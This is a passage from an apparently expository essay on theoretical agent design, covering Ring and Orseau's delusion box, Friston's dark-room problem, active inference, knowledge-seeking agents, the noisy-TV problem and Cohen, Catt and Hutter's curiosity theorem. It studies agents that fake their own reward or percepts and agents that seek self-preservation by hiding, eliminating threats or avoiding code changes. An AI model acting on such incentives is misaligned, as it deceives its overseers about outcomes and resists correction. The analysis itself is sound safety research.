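Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to keep observing the world. It prefers improbable histories, so it seeks percepts that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Percepts it writes itself would look the same in every world with a box, so they can't help it tell those worlds apart. Ring and Orseau claim only that the ideal version of this agent will not consistently use the box, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable of the four designs for a general artificial intelligence.

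### If the agent's code can change

So far, the agent could blind itself without risk, because nothing in the world could harm it. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the world, where both the agent and its environment can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever code is stored there. The agent is now mortal, in the sense that a change to its code could stop it from pursuing its goal.

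For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if it has its original code and 0 otherwise. This agent explores only as far as it expects exploration to be safe. Suppose that whenever it takes a certain action, its environment deletes its code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent is confident of this, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

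The reward-maximising agent can turn into a survival agent. In Ring and Orseau's simplest case, its code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the delusion box to show a reward of zero. The ideal agent gets a reward of 1 from the box at every step with its original code and 0 with the simpleton's code, so its reward matches the survival agent's utility function.

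For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau imagine a simpleton that sets the box to pass on the world's percepts unchanged. In a complex world, this would cause many wrong predictions for a long time. The agent can avoid them only by keeping its original code, so it too behaves much like a survival agent.

But the predictor is a survival agent that can't see the world, because it has to replace its percepts with ones it can forecast. The reward-maximising agent can fake its reward and still watch for threats. Ring and Orseau call the predictor's situation a "cruel dilemma", since it needs information about the world to live longer but has to make wrong predictions to get it.

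Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and predicts perfectly while it uses the box. At each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something will alter its code, after which all its predictions fail. If it stays in the box, it can expect about 632 correct predictions. It could instead watch the world for 100 steps, get half of its predictions wrong, remove the threat and then return to the box. If we ignore the risk during those 100 steps, this would give it 950 correct predictions, so it should watch the world first. If the risk were only 1 in 100,000 at each step, staying in the box would give it about 995, so it should stay. But it can't estimate the risk well without watching the world.

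Ring and Orseau do not determine what the agent would decide, but they suspect that it would find the box appealing. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent in a similar position might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent could presumably do the same. Their argument that it would resemble the survival agent relies on a single kind of simpleton, so it does not establish that every mortal predictor would behave this way. It does show that an agent can want to be left undisturbed even when its goal is not defined in terms of survival or other agents.

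### The dark room

An agent that can't alter its percepts can still go somewhere dull, where prediction is easy. This possibility has caused problems for neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. According to the theory, living things survive by minimising free energy, a quantity that is never lower than their surprise. Surprise here means log loss, calculated from the probability that an organism's model gave to what it sensed. Minimising surprise is therefore a form of correct prediction that takes into account how confident the guesses are as well as whether they are right.

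The objection is that a dark, silent room contains hardly any surprises, yet most animals don't find one and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark discuss this in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Thornton points out that surprise depends on where the probabilities come from. If they are the frequencies of raw sensations, the organism minimises surprise by staying in the dark room. If the organism may interpret its sensations however it likes, almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some interpretation, so the theory becomes true by definition.

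Friston replies that the objection rests on a confusion between the entropy of the sensations themselves, H(s), and their average surprise relative to the organism's model m, H(s|m). H(s) is low in a dark room because nothing changes, but the theory concerns H(s|m). An animal whose model predicts a rich and changing environment will find a dark room surprising and leave, whereas animals that live in caves have models that predict darkness.

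Thornton is not satisfied, and in his conversation with Friston and Clark he imagines four camera robots at a football match, all of which minimise surprise. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. One robot expects pictures to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects patterned surfaces, so it wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag in a back room. A third knows about football and elephants, so it recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Thornton could add any number of robots, each with its own probabilities and its own way of reducing surprise.

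Friston answers that only one of these models would have the lowest average surprise, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Clark objects that someone must first decide what job the robots have to do and how long a period to average over.

As a theory of animals, surprise minimisation has to explain why they leave the dark room, but an engineer who gave an agent this goal would have to expect it to stay. Friston's reply helps the engineer little, because it relies on a model that keeps expecting variety, and a universal predictor would soon stop expecting it. A very short program prints nothing but darkness, so the predictor would make only a few errors in the room. A planner with a long horizon would accept those errors in return for a lifetime without any more.

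### Can a prediction be a wish?

The psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the argument in 2020 in *The Dark Room Problem*. Hunger would make a person leave the room, but not someone who cared only about prediction errors, because hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. When they consider the reply that hunger would drive anyone out, they quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who remarks that he could lie there and predict perfectly well that he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die.

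As Sun and Firestone present it, Friston's reply is that people have predictions about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". Staying would then be a prediction error, and leaving would correct it. Sun and Firestone accept that this would make the agent leave the room, but they compare it with B. F. Skinner's theory that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky thought such an explanation was either false or so flexible that it explained nothing, and Sun and Firestone have the same worry about self-prediction. For example, we could say that people give to charity because they predict that they will, but this hardly explains why they do it.

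They also describe a problem that matters more for the design of an agent. Suppose a thirsty person predicts that they are drinking water. The person can remove the error by drinking, or by predicting that they will stay thirsty. Changing the prediction is often easier, so an agent that cares only about accuracy has no reason to drink. If the prediction could not be revised, the agent would have to drink, but people do revise it when the water is unsafe or they are on hunger strike.

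Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that organisms need optimistic predictions. An animal's body keeps expecting enough glucose throughout a famine, which makes the animal search for food. Organisms act on predictions they hold with high confidence, or "precision", and revise less precise ones to fit the evidence. For example, a child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics may find that she isn't and lower her expectations. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have more precision than expectations about food. Van de Cruys and colleagues see no essential difference between goals and predictions.

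This answers the question of when to act, but it gives up accuracy as the only goal. An agent that keeps predicting it will have enough glucose during a famine, despite the evidence, is not trying to predict as accurately as it can. Sun and Firestone make a similar point in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They argue that being optimistic means predicting what one wants, so calling an agent's predictions optimistic brings desires back into a theory that was supposed to do without them. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip and a thermostat, where every bodily expectation comes true, and doubt that anyone would stay.

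Their best counterexample is a person who predicts that they will drink too much on a night out, and so asks friends to keep watch. If people acted to make their predictions come true, this person would drink more, and the friends would encourage it. People can predict one outcome and work toward another, which is hard to represent with a single state that serves as both forecast and goal.

Not all of Friston's defenders like the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that an agent whose model favours dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" when it sat in one.

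Another reply, from *Curious Inferences* by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, is that an agent that wants to avoid surprise in the long term has to explore now, even if this brings more surprise at first. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long term is, and mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. The reply has a further weakness for an artificial predictor, because exploring improves its predictions only if it will later have to predict the world. An agent that could stay safely in a dark room or a delusion box would never use what it had learned.

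### How active inference escapes

Active inference extends the free-energy theory from perception to action. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents it as a view of an agent as an "active predictor", and sets it beside the more familiar view of an agent as a utility maximiser. The active predictor chooses a policy π with a low expected free energy:

$$\mathcal F(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbf E_\pi\bigl[-\log g(x_t)\bigr]-\sum_t I_\pi(x_t;z_t)$$

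Here $x_t$ is the observation at step t and $z_t$ is the state of the world, which the agent can't see directly. $\mathbf E_\pi$ is the average over the futures the agent expects if it follows π. The last term, $I_\pi$, is the information about the state that the agent expects to get from the observation. The goal distribution g assigns high probability to the observations the agent is meant to prefer. The first sum is therefore the agent's expected surprise, where surprise is measured against g rather than the agent's own predictions.

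If we replaced g with the agent's own forecast, the first sum would measure only how uncertain the agent was about its observations. Levine notes that an agent minimising this would go to the most predictable place it could find. The goal distribution and the information term are the standard answers to this dark-room objection, and a small example shows how much each contributes.

Suppose the agent can sit in a dark room, where it always sees darkness, or in a garden, where it sees one of four equally likely scenes. It can tell from the scene which of four states the garden is in. Let g assign darkness a probability of 1/64 and divide the rest equally among the four scenes. With base-2 logarithms, the amounts per step are as follows.

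| | Dark room | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise, measured against the agent's own forecast | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Expected information about the state | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Expected surprise, measured against g | 6 bits | 2.02 bits |
| Free energy with the agent's own forecast in place of g | 0 | 0 |
| Free energy with g | 6 | 0.02 |

An agent that minimised only surprise against its own forecast would choose the dark room. Adding the information term makes the room and the garden equally good, so curiosity removes the agent's reason to prefer the room but gives it no reason to leave, and g is needed to make the garden better. More generally, subtracting information from surprise against one's own forecast leaves only the noise in the observations, and a dark room has no noise.

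The agent would stay in the room if g instead gave darkness a probability of 15/16 and each scene 1/64, because the free energy would then be about 0.09 in the room and 4 in the garden. This agent would be one of Friston's cave animals. It and the original agent have the same beliefs about what they would see in each place, and can predict it equally well.

Levine shows that g serves as a utility function. If the utility of a future is the sum of $\log g(x_t)$ over its steps, minimising the first sum in the formula is the same as maximising expected utility. In Levine's words, "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) draws a similar distinction between active inference without preferences, where minimising free energy produces a good fit between beliefs and the world, and active inference with preferences,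 where value also counts.

This also clarifies a continuing dispute. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated the dark-room objection and concluded that perception and action must be for more than reducing surprise. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a 2026 review, replies that surprise is relative to a model, and models differ between species and individuals. The reply is correct that the theory does not predict that every creature would seek a dark room. But Godfrey-Smith's conclusion seems right when the goal is accurate prediction, because the model keeps a creature out of the room only if it includes preferences as well as forecasts.

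Predictive ability looked attractive as a goal because nobody would have to define what is good. Active inference avoids the dark room by using a g set by a person or by evolution, but setting g determines which observations count as good. This is a considerable drawback for Tegmark's proposal.

A well-chosen g does not remove the incentive to use a delusion box either. Levine describes a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37 °C, so it finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. It could instead use a delusion box to make its senses report 37 °C, which would reduce the first sum in the formula by just as much. Only the information term discourages this, and it is enough only while the creature can get enough information from the world to outweigh that reduction.

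## Does it help to reward learning instead?

A prediction-seeking agent prefers dull percepts because new ones lead it to make errors. An agent that gained from new percepts would prefer those instead, so it would leave the dark room. It would also have little use for a delusion box because an agent can't fake knowledge the way it can fake reward, as Laurent Orseau explains in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

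Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, placed the knowledge-seeking agent halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Its only goal is to explore its world completely and optimally. Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, explained that such an agent doesn't need a teacher to define its rewards, as AIXI does, and that this need keeps AIXI from being fully autonomous. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that compares variants of AIXI in simulation, adds that knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the hypotheses and their starting weights. Tegmark's proposal is attractive for the same reason.

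But "learning" can mean several things, and the agents that result behave very differently.

### Surprise, information and compression

Surprise is the simplest measure. Let ξ be the agent's mixture of hypotheses, h the history and a the latest action. A percept e then earns

$$u(e)=-\log_2 \xi(e\mid ha)$$

This goal is the reverse of minimizing log loss, so the agent gains from the surprise that a forecaster would want to avoid. It earns nothing for a percept it was sure of, and 10 bits for one to which it gave a probability of 1/1,024. Its expected surprise is the entropy of its forecast, so it is an entropy-seeking agent.

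The second measure is information gain, which looks at the agent's beliefs instead of its percepts. If w(ν | h) is the current weight of hypothesis ν, the agent's uncertainty is the entropy of these weights:

$$H(w)=-\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\log_2 w(\nu\mid h)$$

Sixteen equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 4 bits. A percept that rules out half of them leaves 3 bits, so the agent has gained 1 bit of information. A single percept can also increase uncertainty, by discrediting a hypothesis that the agent was almost sure of, but the expected change is never an increase. Aslanides derives the expected gain from an action as

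$$\mathbf E[G]=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)\log_2\frac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{\xi(e\mid ha)}$$

The fraction compares what one hypothesis predicts with what the mixture predicts. If all the hypotheses make the same predictions about an action, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent expects to learn nothing. An information-seeking agent therefore looks for actions about which its hypotheses make different predictions.

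Compression progress, an idea of Jürgen Schmidhuber's, is the third measure. Suppose that a learner stores its history in compressed form, and that C(h; p) is the number of bits it needs when it uses model p. When it replaces an old model with a better one, it earns

$$C(h;p_{\text{old}})-C(h;p_{\text{new}})$$

The agent is rewarded for improving its model, so it gets no reward for a history that was easy to compress from the start or for one that stays impossible to compress.

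### Ten steps in front of a screen

Suppose an agent has to choose one of three screens and watch it for ten steps. Each screen shows a 0 or a 1 at every step. The first always shows 0. The second shows the tosses of a coin that the agent knows is fair. The third repeats a pattern of 4 bits, and the agent considers all 16 possible patterns equally likely.

| Over ten steps | Constant screen | Fair coin | Repeating pattern |
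|---|---|---|---|
| Expected correct predictions | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Total surprise | 0 bits | 10 bits | 4 bits |
| Information gained | 0 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

On the third screen, the agent has to guess the first four bits, so it expects to get two of them right. After that it knows the pattern and gets the other six right. Only the first four bits surprise it or teach it anything.

All three agents have the same beliefs about the screens, but the prediction-seeking agent chooses the constant screen, the entropy-seeking agent chooses the coin, and the information-seeking agent chooses the pattern.

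Compression progress also favours the pattern, but the amount depends on the learner. One that doesn't know the screen repeats itself first stores 10 bits. Once it notices the repetition, it needs only 4 bits and a short note that they repeat, so it saves a little less than 6 bits. An ideal learner that knows about the repetition from the start needs only 4 bits. It can save those 4 by making the pattern part of its model, but only if the model's length isn't counted. If the length is counted, it saves nothing, because the 4 bits have only moved into the model. Neither the coin tosses, which take 10 bits under any model, nor the constant screen, which takes none, allows any saving.

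Compression progress also differs from information gain in that it can come from old data. An ideal Bayesian agent has already drawn every conclusion from its past percepts, so it can learn only from new ones. A learner with limited computing power can go back to old data and find a regularity it had missed. With a large enough store of unexamined data, it could sit in a dark room for years and keep making progress.

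### The trouble with noise

Surprise is a poor measure of learning because the coin surprises the agent at every toss, yet the agent learns nothing from it. In general, expected surprise is the sum of the information the agent expects to gain and the noise that would remain even if it knew which hypothesis was true.

Suppose instead that a coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and that the agent considers both equally likely. The first toss gives 1 bit of surprise, of which 0.81 bits are noise and 0.19 are information. The agent can never gain more than 1 bit of information from this coin, because it has only two possibilities to tell apart. But every toss adds 0.81 bits of noise, which comes to more than 800 bits after 1,000 tosses.

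In a deterministic world there is no noise, so the goals of seeking surprise and learning coincide. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, explains that a single percept that contradicts a deterministic hypothesis refutes it, whereas an unlikely percept only makes a stochastic hypothesis less credible. So an agent that seeks surprise in a deterministic world is also seeking percepts that eliminate hypotheses, but in a world with chance events it may only be seeking noise.

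Aslanides tested this in a simulated maze, where a square next to the agent's starting point produced random percepts. So many percepts were possible that each was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the square and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the maze. Aslanides compares the square to a detuned television that an entropy-seeking agent would never stop watching.

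Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In 2018 a team led by Yuri Burda demonstrated it in agents that the team trained by rewarding their prediction errors. When the team put a television in a virtual maze and let an agent change channels, the agent learned to find its way much more slowly.

### What knowledge-seeking agents provably learn

The early results concern deterministic environments. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its expected value converges to the best value still possible from its position. Here, value is the agent's own measure of knowledge rather than reward. Orseau proved in 2011 that his agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a range of horizons. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking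 agent have this property in all deterministic computable environments.

In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) switched from surprise to information gain so that the theory would also cover chance events. Their agent works with any list of stochastic hypotheses and any starting weights, including all computable environments under a version of the universal prior. They show that the agent does not treat noise as information and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

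AIXI has no such guarantee, so it can stay wrong forever about what is behind a door it never opens. An information-seeking agent opens the door or finds out what is behind it some other way. If "the ability to predict the future" means having accurate probabilities, including for things the agent has not tried, rewarding information gain comes closer to Tegmark's goal than rewarding correct predictions. A prediction-seeking agent has no reason to acquire this ability if it can get its reward without it.

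Even this agent need not become certain which hypothesis is true. Aslanides's example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can refute it, and after Tuesday there is always a version with a later date. The agent can still predict well, because the later versions make the same predictions for the near future and the universal prior gives little total weight to versions with an early date.

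Leike and Hutter also showed that both kinds of agent are limit computable, like the corresponding version of AIXI, if the agent lives for a finite time and accepts any policy whose value is within ε of the best. For exactly optimal policies, they proved limit computability only for a machine with an oracle for the halting problem, a device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. They left open whether an easier method exists, but expected that none does.

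They also found that an entropy-seeking agent can go wrong without any television, because of programs that stop producing output. Suppose that an agent cares only about its next percept and considers two environments equally likely. It has two possible actions:

- Action α produces a percept with a probability of only 0.1. The percept is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second.
- Action β produces a percept with a probability of 0.5, and it is 0 in both environments.

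Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, α and β, to maximize its expected surprise. Only α can tell the agent which environment it is in, and it can learn nothing from β. The agent's mixture over environments gives each of α's two percepts a probability of 0.05, and β's one percept a probability of 0.5. Otherwise the environment ends, which adds no surprise. The expected surprise is therefore 2 × 0.05 × 4.32, or 0.432 bits, for α and 0.5 × 1, or 0.5 bits, for β, so the agent chooses β.

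The error comes from the missing probability. The agent counts a 0 after β as surprising because the environment might have ended, although no other percept was possible. Leike and Hutter fix this by rescaling the probabilities of the possible percepts so that they add up to 1. Then α is worth 1 bit and β nothing, so the agent chooses correctly. The agent's approximate version remains limit computable. But rescaling also makes the agent plan as if the environment could not end, which is a strange assumption if the missing probability stands for the agent's death.

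### Knowledge-seeking agents in a maze

The proofs cover agents with unlimited computing power. Aslanides compared simple versions of these agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward three times out of four. Each agent planned six steps ahead by sampling possible futures. Aslanides measured how much of the reachable maze each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

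Aslanides tested two kinds of entropy-seeking agent. The "Shannon" agent received a reward of $-\log_2\xi(e\mid ha)$ for each percept, as above. The "Square" agent received $-\xi(e\mid ha)$, which also favours improbable percepts but never rises above 0. Aslanides ran all the agents with two models. One model specified everything about the maze except the dispenser's location. With the other, the agent had to learn about each square separately.

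| Agent | Explored when only the dispenser's place is unknown | Explored when every square is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking (Square) | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking (Shannon) | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. In the first column, they are so large that the differences between the agents mean little by themselves. In the second column, the information-seeking agent is clearly ahead.

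The same goal led to very different amounts of exploration under the two models. Under the first, the agent wants only to find the dispenser's location, so it has no reason to visit more squares once it has found the dispenser. Under the second, the agent learns nothing about other squares from what it finds on one, so it keeps exploring. The score counts squares visited rather than knowledge gained, so an agent using the first model scores lower if it happens to find the dispenser early.

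Aslanides attributes the Shannon agent's poor score partly to its planner, which must assume a maximum utility. Surprise has no maximum, because a percept can always be less probable. After many visits to an empty square, the agent assigns a very low probability to a reward appearing there, so seeing one would give it very high utility. The planner handles these rare, high-utility events badly, and the agent ends up pursuing them.

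Under the first model, both entropy-seeking agents collected more reward than a reward-maximising Bayesian agent, and this result remained unexplained. The dispenser was the maze's only source of both noise and reward, so an agent that sought noise would stay near it. That explains why the entropy-seeking agents did well, but not why the reward-maximising agent did so much worse with the same beliefs and planning. Aslanides considered a fault in the planning code but thought it implausible. The unexplained result is also a reason for caution about the other scores, since those agents used the same planner.

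### Curiosity and the cat

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. The three agents it discusses maximise reward, but two of them explore by seeking information.

Much research on learning agents avoids this danger by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Without this assumption, the agent has to find out which actions are dangerous, and the obvious way is to try them.

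Suppose an agent has pulled a lever 100 times without benefit and decides never to pull it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the highest possible reward for ever after the 101st pull. If that is the true environment, the agent falls short of the optimum at every step after its decision. To be strongly asymptotically optimal, it has to allow for this environment, for the one in which the 102nd pull brings the reward, and so on. It must therefore keep pulling the lever for ever, though it can do so more and more rarely. The same argument applies to any sequence of actions that a computer program can specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

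Now suppose that each pull has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. The chance of surviving 10,000 pulls is about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero as the number of pulls grows. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They compare this to mental hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction. Removing all such means also removes many ordinary abilities.

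The proof assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way to receive almost the highest reward forever. An agent in heaven would have no reason to try anything else. The three known agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss keep trying everything even without this assumption. The result holds however destruction is defined, because the agent will eventually cause any event that stays possible. A slightly weaker version covers agents whose shortfall disappears only on average over time.

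The theorem shows that the standard is a bad one to aim for, but not that a curious machine would soon break itself. An agent that explores more and more rarely could survive for a very long time. One of the three authors remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

AIXI is safer here because it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that, but there is a 50 per cent chance that this step never comes. The agent values a reward a tenth less for each step it has to wait. At the start, pressing the second button once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes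 99 per cent sure that the second button will never give a reward. Another attempt would then be worth at most about 0.46, which is less than the first button's 0.5. The agent therefore returns to the first button for good, though it may be wrong about the second.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert but must reliably avoid disasters. However, Mentee isn't guaranteed to discover anything that the mentor would never try.

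The theorem doesn't directly apply to a pure information-seeking agent, which has no reward to maximise. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This makes sense, because an agent in a trap has nothing more to learn. But the agent seems to avoid traps only while there is enough left to learn outside them.

Suppose an agent that values only information has plenty of time and can safely collect 20 bits. It also has a lever that is equally likely to be harmless or to leave it facing a dark screen for ever. Pulling the lever would reveal which, providing 1 more bit. If the agent pulls the lever first, it can expect 11 bits, since it has only an even chance of collecting the other 20. If it never pulls the lever, it gets 20. Its best plan is to collect the 20 bits and then pull the lever, for a total of 21. An agent that cared about anything besides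 information would have a reason not to pull the lever.

### When nothing is left to learn

In the example with three screens, the information-seeking agent has learned everything after four steps. For the other six steps, and any after that, all three screens are worth nothing to it, so its goal no longer favours any action over another.

This happened in Aslanides's maze. With the first model, once the information-seeking agent was certain of the dispenser's position, every action had a value of zero. The program broke ties at random, so the agent wandered onto squares it hadn't seen before, which accounts for at least part of its lead over the entropy-seeking agents under that model. Those agents stayed at the dispenser indefinitely, because its random rewards were the only thing left that they couldn't predict.

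An agent that starts with finite uncertainty can gain only a limited amount of information. Cohen and colleagues construct their prior to make this uncertainty finite, so their agent explores less and less. In a world as rich as ours, though, an agent with a wide range of hypotheses might always have more to learn, with each further bit harder to get. A reward-maximising agent would then stop exploring because exploring would no longer increase its expected reward. A pure information-seeking agent values only information, so if it had no better way to learn, it would build an enormous apparatus to gain a thousandth of a bit, however much this harmed others.

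Combining the two goals avoids both problems. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp maximises reward most of the time, but explores for a while whenever the information it could gain rises above a threshold, which falls over time. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version and proved that its average shortfall in reward goes to zero in every computable stochastic environment. As there is less to learn, the agent spends a smaller share of its time exploring. But because it never stops exploring altogether, it is still one of the agents that Cohen and colleagues expect to be destroyed or incapacitated.

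Engineers face a similar decision when they choose experiments. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) contrasts Bayesian optimisation, which selects the trials that promise the best result, with Bayesian experimental design, which selects those that promise the most information, often without an explicit measure of success. It argues that the two can rarely be separated cleanly in real systems. Active inference combines them in one formula, but someone has to choose its goal distribution g, just as someone has to choose BayesExp's rewards. A goal of pure learning was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

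## Can predictive ability be measured objectively?

Making predictive ability the goal also requires someone to decide how much each possible world should count when measuring that ability. This problem arises even for a forecaster that only watches the world from outside.

### A record and an ability

We can easily score a record of predictions by counting the correct ones or adding up the log loss, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same answer. But predictive ability also includes how well a forecaster would do on sequences it hasn't seen. A forecaster that always predicts rain has a perfect record after a week of daily rain, but we can infer little from this about how it would do in a dry week.

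If we measure predictive ability by the average number of correct guesses over all sequences, weighted equally, every forecaster has the same ability. Suppose a forecaster has to guess ten bits and sees each bit after guessing it. Whatever rule it follows, each pattern of hits and misses occurs on exactly one of the 1,024 possible sequences, so it gets five bits right on average. Solomonoff induction therefore scores the same as a forecaster that always guesses 0. Log loss does separate the two, but the best forecaster is then one that gives every bit a probability of one half and never learns anything.

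Researchers call results of this kind No Free Lunch theorems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule is known to leave 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, including 0. But another rule, which takes the remainder after dividing x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) by 19, also leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged and turns 0 into 9. Altogether, $19^{16}$ rules fit the three known values, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0.

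Experience can't be the ultimate source of our preference for the plain rule, because learning which rules to expect is itself a prediction problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each of which is born with a fixed rule and dies on any day it answers wrongly. If the population starts as an even sample of all possible rules, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, when only one in 19 survives. They can beat chance only if the original population already favoured some rules over others.

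An ability therefore needs a weighting over possible worlds. If w(ν) is the weight of world ν, the predictive ability of a forecaster p is

$$A_w(p)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\mathbf E_{\nu}[\text{score of }p]$$

This measure of predictive ability has the same form as the Legg-Hutter measure, with a score for predictions in place of reward. If predictions are scored by log loss, the best forecaster is the one that predicts with the mixture of worlds weighted by w, so the choice of weights determines which forecaster scores best. Solomonoff induction scores best under the universal prior, so the measure is objective only if there is something special about that prior.

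### A constant that can be very large

The universal prior depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Suppose machine V can run any program written for machine U if it first reads an interpreter of c bits. Every U-program of ℓ bits then has a version of ℓ + c bits on V, so for every sequence x

$$M_V(x)\ge 2^{-c}M_U(x)$$

A forecaster that uses V therefore loses at most c bits more than one that uses U, however long the sequence.

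In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) compare this kind of fixed loss with the loss from having to learn. Suppose Solomonoff induction has to learn the two parameters of an ordinary statistical model from 1,000 observations. Their bound allows it to lose about 10 bits more than a forecaster that knew the best parameter values from the start, plus a constant for describing the model. The constant could easily be hundreds of bits.

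The choice of programming language stops mattering in the long run, but every actual record is finite. If translating between two languages takes an interpreter of 2,000 bits, the choice can add up to 2,000 bits to a forecaster's loss. A forecaster that gives every binary symbol a probability of one half loses 1 bit per symbol. Over a million symbols, the interpreter adds at most 0.2 per cent of that loss. Over 1,000 symbols it could add twice that loss, so the limit does not ensure that a forecaster does better than one that always assigns one half.

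Someone who chooses the machine after seeing the record can get almost any result. For example, given a record of 1,000 coin tosses, they can build a machine that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 1, the machine prints the record and then zeros forever. If it is 0, the machine runs the rest of the program on U. This machine is universal because it can run every U-program with one extra bit added. A forecaster that uses it loses at most 1 bit on the record, whereas one that uses U almost certainly loses about 1,000.

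Sterkenburg stresses that it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then let the sequence grow, its complexities per symbol on the two machines converge. If we fix the sequence first, the difference between two machines "can be literally anything". Even two machines fixed in advance will forever give different forecasts on some sequences.

We could exclude contrived machines if we could say what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to answer this by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looking for the long-run share of time spent on each machine. Leike and Hutter report that no stable shares exist. They add that we could require a short interpreter between our machine and a standard one, but we would then have to choose the standard machine.

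### Why a forecaster recovers from a bad prior

A bad prior does limited damage to a passive forecaster. Suppose a forecaster puts 99.9 per cent of its starting weight on the hypothesis that the sequence is ten zeros followed by ones forever, and the other 0.1 per cent on the ordinary universal mixture. Its prior is still universal, because every computable hypothesis has some weight.

After ten zeros, this forecaster assigns almost all its probability to a 1 coming next. If another 0 comes, that rules out the false hypothesis, and the forecaster's predictions then match the ordinary mixture's exactly. The mistake adds about 10 bits of loss in total. The forecaster always receives this correction because the next symbol arrives regardless of what it predicts.

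An agent that acts may never get the correction. Leike and Hutter prove this with a "dogmatic" prior, which can make AIXI follow any computable policy π, however foolish. They define an environment ν that produces the same percepts as the ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever. For a small number ε, the dogmatic prior is

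$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent obeys π, every percept is equally probable under ν and ξ, so the weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). If we scale values so that the maximum is 1, disobeying is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because it earns no reward if ν is true. Obeying is worth at least the value of π under ξ. AIXI therefore obeys as long as that value stays above ε.

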